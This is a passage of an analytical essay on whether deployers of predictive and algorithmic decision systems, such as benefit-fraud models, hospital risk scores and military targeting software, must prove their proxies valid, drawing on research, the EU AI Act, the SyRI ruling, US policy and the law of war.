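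In their draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they make the narrower claim that it fails on its own terms.

Their definition also excludes many of the systems that have gone wrong. Robodebt used no machine learning, predictive policing chooses places rather than people, and Amsterdam's Smart Check learned from investigators' past judgements. Lavender reportedly estimated whether someone was already a militant, which isn't a future outcome. If deployers of these systems should also bear the burden of proof, the argument has to rest on more than the seven flaws.

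### The alternative is also flawed

A deployer can reply that people would make worse decisions without the model. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence, which goes back to parole studies in the 1920s. One analysis pooled 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules. The rules were better by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

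Recht argues that judging by averages almost guarantees this result. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 70 of them will stay out of trouble after release. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times, and no method can be expected to do better without information from outside the files. A psychologist who predicted that 30 of them would fail, using only these files, would be right about 58 times on average.

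Like the bail studies, this research treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so it does not address the gap between label and target. It also covers only questions with a few possible answers.

The reply does succeed against any demand for a perfect proxy. A deployer need only show that the system serves the target better than the realistic alternative. Wang and colleagues partly concede this, since they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm.

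The realistic alternative is often a set of fixed categories. Liu and colleagues cite a study of American housing vouchers in which the priority categories mixed health needs, local ties and ideas about the "deserving poor", and nobody had tested whether they improved anyone's housing. Wang and colleagues suggest categories that the public can debate, such as those used to ration the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. They also suggest partial lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

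Another option is to help whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

Field results vary too much for a deployer to assume that its own system will help. Liu and colleagues report that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, while a study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested little or no effect.

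### A better label may exist

The hospital case counts against the fourth step of the argument because it shows that at least one of the seven flaws can sometimes be fixed. The manufacturer cut the measured disparity by 84% by changing the label, while still using machine learning to make predictions about individuals.

A better label was available because the hospital had also recorded its patients' illnesses. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain why more data may not help when no such record exists. Let o be everything on file and z the hidden fact that matters. Any account of how they relate has the form

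p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The files can reveal p(o) but not q, the relationship between the files and the hidden fact. If a city confirms 100 breaches of its benefit rules, it may have detected half of 200 breaches or a tenth of 1,000. Collecting the same kind of files for ten more years would not show which is true.

The city could settle it with outside evidence, such as a random audit, or defend an assumption about its detection rate. If a range of possibilities remains, Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the city's action is justified across the whole range. Sending every claimant a reminder about the rules might be, but stopping payments might be justified only if breaches are common.

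### When screening only offers help

Some programmes use a score only to offer something useful. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study this type of screening and assume that false positives do no harm. They measure a system's value as the share of the worst-off people it finds:

V = P(selected | among the worst-off)

They compare improving the predictions with screening more people as ways to raise V. A small increase in screening usually raises V more than a similar improvement in prediction, except when the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. They find the same pattern in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers.

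In the earlier example of 1,000 households, the government selected 200 using a score with a correlation of 0.6 and reached 99 of the poorest 200. A score with a correlation of 0.8 would reach about 130. Keeping the old score but selecting 400 households would reach about 150. Which option is better value depends on how much the extra places and the better data cost.

A lighter burden of proof seems right for the people such a programme selects, as long as the offer comes without conditions. It would not be right for Allegheny, where a flag can lead to an investigation and the removal of a child.

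People whom a helping programme misses, by contrast, may not know that it assessed them. The hospital algorithm was used only to offer extra care, and it harmed sick patients by leaving them out. Those patients had no reason to know that anyone had scored them, so they could not have complained about their scores or taken on the burden of proving that the proxy was inadequate.

### Who has the evidence

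Deployers' access to evidence is a stronger reason for putting the burden on them than the claim that all such systems share unfixable flaws. A deployer has the files, can usually demand information from its supplier, and can order an audit. Outsiders, such as the hospital's patients, have none of these advantages. Researchers found the fault in the hospital algorithm only because they had unusual access, and journalists could not test Rotterdam's model properly because the city withheld the labels.

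Two of the five steps therefore need changing, because the fourth is too strong and the second lacks a comparison with the alternatives. The third is plausible for the label problem, which affects every system whose target nobody can observe. The conclusion holds in a more limited form. Deployers must show that the proxy is good enough, and they must show more when a wrong flag can do more harm. Wang and colleagues would likewise demand more of a system that imposes a burden, such as detention, than of one that gives out an opportunity, and more of a system that people cannot choose to avoid.

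US employment law divides the burden between the parties. *Disparate impact* claims challenge a policy that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. According to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), the plaintiff must first show that the policy has this effect. The employer must then show that the policy is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by offering an alternative that serves the employer's interest with less disparity. This last stage suits disputes over written tests better than disputes over models, because a rejected applicant will rarely have the data to build a better algorithm.

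Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, in which the institution states the exact claim it makes about people, the evidence for it, and the uses the evidence supports. If the evidence falls short, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim, and might have to reconsider past decisions. A person who asks for a review would not have to prove a hidden trait, such as their honesty.

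A model that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina comes close to meeting this standard. Its target is clearly defined and has visible signs, and researchers tested the model against specialists' diagnoses. This supports using it for detection, but a clinic would need further evidence before letting it guide treatment.

Others treat the duty as one of deliberation. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, turn ideas from validity theory into questions for an organisation to discuss before it builds anything. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, argue that predictions used to share out social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, which people can broadly accept as a basis for action. A caseworker could more easily defend "this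 family has three young children and no income" as a public reason than a score of 18.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts part of the burden on *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and part on deployers. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and several uses in policing. It is less clear whether they include a model that only selects claimants for investigation. Three articles bear directly on proxies:

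- Article 10 covers data. Providers must examine their data for likely biases and gaps, and Article 10(2)(d) requires them to formulate their assumptions about what the data measure and represent.
- Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 covers accuracy. A system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions.

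Article 10(2)(d) covers the measurement step, which ordinary model testing leaves out. A provider that used overpayments to stand for fraud would have to state that assumption in writing, where a regulator could question it. But writing down an assumption is much easier than proving it, and the Act does not require a random audit. Article 15 doesn't require providers to measure accuracy against the target, so the maker of the hospital algorithm could have declared high accuracy at predicting costs. For most public-service uses, providers also check their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

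These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. No court has therefore decided how good a proxy has to be under Articles 10 and 15.

In a few cases the Act makes that judgement itself. Article 5 bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Mukundan and colleagues link this ban to a passage in the Act's preamble on the scientific limits of such systems. Article 5 also bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Reporting high accuracy does not exempt a provider from either ban.

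The Act has two large gaps for the systems discussed so far. It covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It almost certainly would not cover software that divides a yearly income by 26 or runs a simple search for an old immigration record. Article 2 also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act would cover a police force's use of the same software for ordinary law enforcement.

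### The SyRI judgment

The most important European ruling on a system of this type relied on human rights law and predates the AI Act. It concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a Dutch government system that combined records from different agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups and two individuals sued the state.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, so it had to decide whether the system struck a fair balance between its benefits and its intrusion into people's lives. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use the information to avoid detection. The court therefore could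 not verify how SyRI worked or whether it treated people in poor neighbourhoods fairly. The law also did not require the government to tell people that it had marked them as a risk.

The court found that nobody outside the government could check SyRI's proxies, and it counted this against the state without finding that the proxies were bad. In effect, the government failed to meet its burden of proof because it kept its evidence secret.

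Mukundan and colleagues want courts to apply similar reasoning more generally. Drawing on a 2017 privacy judgment by India's Supreme Court, they argue that when a benefit depends on an inference, courts should give it weight only to the extent that the institution has supported the inference with evidence. If a fraud model is right in 30% of cases, the state could not claim the benefits of a model that is always right.

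The ruling leaves room for some secrecy. The judges objected to a system without enough safeguards to make up for its lack of transparency, so a government might satisfy them by letting an independent body inspect a confidential model. Such an inspection would also suit formulas that people could manipulate, such as Colombia's poverty score.

### American rules for high-impact AI

In the United States, the main federal rules come from M-25-21, a White House memorandum of April 2025. It applies to agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its expected benefits and whether the data suit that purpose. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and give people who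 receive a negative decision access to human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver.

Agencies apply these rules through their own policies. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised directive at the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the SAVE system for checking citizenship. The department still bans relying solely on AI for arrests, searches, civil penalties or denials of benefits. But its chief AI officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy and the officer documents the technical and operational reasons.

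A decision may fall outside a ban on relying "solely" on AI if a person briefly approves it. The "principal basis" test in the definition of high-impact AI is broader and would cover such a decision. Neither rule clearly covers SAVE's searches, because looking up an old record may not count as AI.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, gives the clearest official American account of construct validity in its playbook for managing AI risks. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the playbook distinguishes construct validity from other kinds of validity and discusses proxies for attributes such as honesty and suitability for a job. Agencies do not have to follow its advice.

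### Doubt and verification in the law of war

In war, the law already puts the burden on the attacker. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets out the main duties:

- Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones.
- Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.
- Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places normally used for civilian purposes, and names schools as an example.
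- Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object.

The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers that the duties to distinguish and to verify bind all states under customary law. States have disagreed more about the presumption. In 2023 the US Defense Department revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

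None of these rules expresses "doubt" as a percentage. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, an international tribunal asked whether it was reasonable, given the information available to the attacker, to believe that the person was a combatant. An attacker cannot answer that question from a score alone, because a score of 90 out of 100 need not mean a 90% chance of membership, and membership does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

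A score can, however, show how much work verification has to do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a commander must be 95% sure. If p is the share of flags that are correct, the additional evidence must be this many times more likely to appear for a true target than for a civilian:

required strength = (0.95 / 0.05) × (1 − p) / p

| Share of flags that are correct | Required strength of the additional evidence |
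|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 44 |
| 1% | 1,881 |

One Israeli officer described a check in which staff confirmed only that a target was male. That check would fail even in the first row. If all true targets and 90% of the people wrongly flagged are men, its strength is about 1.1. The formula also assumes that the additional evidence is independent of the score, and a second look at the same phone records is not independent.

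The presumption of civilian status protects people only if someone doubts that a target is military. Staff who were confident that the Minab site was military would have had no reason to apply the presumption for schools. For old records, the duty to verify is therefore more important than the presumption, because it requires planners to look for new evidence even when they feel sure.

### Directive 3000.09 and targeting software

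The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many proposed autonomous weapons.

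People often think the directive contains more than it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 text by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision doesn't prohibit any particular weapon either and was not a major change of policy.

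The directive also covers weapon systems, which it defines by whether they can select and engage targets. Software that recommends a name or a building to an officer does not engage a target. On that reading, the directive does not govern Maven's target lists, and it would not govern an American version of Lavender if people ordered the strikes. Such a program could pick a thousand targets for people to approve without needing the senior review that the directive may require for a drone that picks its own target.

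CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing that gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 text still appeared to be current in early October.

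The CSIS proposal would bring targeting software under review, but reviewers would have to examine proxies and source records for the review to be of much use here. A system that recommended the school at Minab would have passed a test that checked only whether the software displayed its recommendations correctly.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have the same limit. Diplomats in Geneva were due to present their work to a review conference in November 2026. Their draft text concerns weapons that engage a target without human intervention, so a treaty based on that definition would not cover a system that suggests targets if an officer approves each one.

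The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams dealt more directly with bad evidence. Under a 2022 action plan, the Pentagon placed specialists in military commands to map where civilians were and help planners avoid mistaking them for targets. The plan also called for staff to challenge a target's identification before an attack, to counter confirmation bias. Like a defence lawyer, the specialists had to look for reasons why a target might be civilian as part of their job. By the time of the Minab strike, the Pentagon had cut most of their posts.

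No one can know whether a specialist would have caught the error at Minab, since earlier reviewers had missed it. But a planner with hundreds of targets to prepare has little reason to look for evidence against any of them, and the teams gave that task to someone else.

### Matching safeguards to failures

No single safeguard deals with every way in which a proxy can fail.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses best | Failure it tends to miss |
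|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Facts the person can recognise as wrong, such as somebody else's flight | People the system should have flagged but didn't |
| No harm until someone has verified the flag | Low precision, and stale or mismatched records | Errors that the verifier's evidence shares with the system |
| Appeal | Mistakes in individual cases | The same mistake in cases where nobody appeals |
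| Correction of source records | Errors that return or spread to other agencies | Accurate records that are poor proxies |
| Published error rates | Rare targets, and unequal errors between groups | Faults in the labels behind the rates |
| Independent audit | Wrong labels and selective labels | Changes made after the audit |
| Expiry dates for records | Facts that were once true | Entries that were wrong from the start |

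Delaying the harm is the safeguard that most directly changes who has to prove what. When HM Revenue & Customs suspended Child Benefit before asking for evidence, about 14,400 eligible claimants temporarily lost payments. If it had kept paying everyone for four more weeks, it would also have paid about 9,300 people whom it later classed as ineligible. If each had one child, at roughly £26 a week, that would have cost about £1 million, which the department could have tried to recover. A short delay costs most agencies much less than that, and is too risky only in rare cases, such as when a child is in immediate danger.

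Appeals are limited evidence of how well a system works. If 1,000 people receive wrong decisions and 50 appeal, an agency that corrects all 50 still leaves 950 mistakes in place. The people who appeal are another selected sample, since they received the letter, understood it and had the time and documents to respond. A low appeal rate may therefore mean that decisions are accurate or that few people can challenge them. Under Robodebt, tribunal rulings that rejected the agency's method helped only the people who had appealed. Requiring agencies to review all similar cases after such a ruling would prevent this from happening again.

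Published error rates help only if the agency reports both false positives and false negatives and says which outcome it measured, such as overpayments or fraud.

Notice and appeal are impossible before the decision to carry out a military strike, and a later correction cannot undo the strike. The remaining safeguards are verification, expiry dates and independent audits, and all three depend on the attacker's own staff or on people the attacker gives access to.
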